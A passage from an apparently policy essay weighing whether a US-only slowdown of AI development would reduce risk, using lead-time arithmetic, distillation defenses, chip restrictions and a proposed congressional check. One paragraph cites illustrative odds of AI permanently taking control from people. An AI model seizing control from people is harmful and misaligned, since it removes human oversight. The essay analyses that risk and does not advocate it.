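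In the calculation above, each month at half speed delays dangerous models by half a month. By the time the United States had used up its lead, it would have gained about 6.5 months if China kept its pace and about 13.5 if China slowed. In his September essay, quoted in The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*, Amodei wrote that "even an extra year or two" could greatly reduce the risk. A unilateral US slowdown would gain even one year only if China slowed. If Lifland is right that many years are needed, a unilateral slowdown wouldn't be nearly enough in either case.

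In an illustration from the AI Futures Project, AI has a 75% chance of permanently taking control from people if development continues at full speed, and about a 40% chance if the United States regulates as strictly as it can while staying ahead. The figures are only examples, but they show how a slowdown could keep the US lead and still leave an enormous risk.

The same test applies to claims that an agreement is infeasible. Semafor's *A new plan emerges for AI apocalypse avoidance* compares the project's plan for a joint pause to a fairy tale in which world leaders set aside politics and greed. This is a forecast that leaders won't try. Judging what would happen if they did requires evidence about inspections and how China would respond to a serious offer.

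### What would settle it

We would learn little about China from a short American trial. Three months at half speed would shorten the American lead by at most 1.5 months, and estimates of that lead have varied by much more. The restrictions of late 2026 may be more informative, because American developers carry on while Chinese developers lose some of what they have been using.

Anthropic says early evidence suggests that its new defenses have cut the data distillers collect by 90% to 99%. If the defenses hold and following American labs matters as much as ChinaTalk thinks, the gap between American and Chinese models should widen during 2027 from 6 or 7 months toward 13 or 14. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* already mentions an estimate of nine months. If the gap instead stays near six months, that would suggest China can keep its pace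 without following.

A wider gap would be harder to interpret, because the chip rule came at about the same time. VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026) reports that the Chinese developer Zhipu was late with a model expected in November, and that its rival Moonshot might go from a major release every six months to fewer than one a year if it lost all its overseas computing power. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told VOA that limits on distillation should first affect updates to existing models, while limits on computing power should mostly affect the next generation. Delayed updates from companies with plenty of chips would therefore be evidence that the limits on distillation were the cause. Another analyst, Paul Triolo, said 2027 would be critical for finding out whether Chinese chips can sustain long training runs. If they can, the American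 lead may be shorter than any of these figures.

If Congress imposed a slowdown, the law could include a check of the American lead over China after seven months. By then the lead would be about 3 months of progress if China had kept its pace, and about 5 if it had slowed. The law could let American developers speed up again if the lead were about 3 months and keep the limit if it were about 5. Evaluators would need access to unreleased American models and would have to allow for Chinese models they couldn't see, so they might not be able to tell from an estimate of 4 months whether China had slowed.
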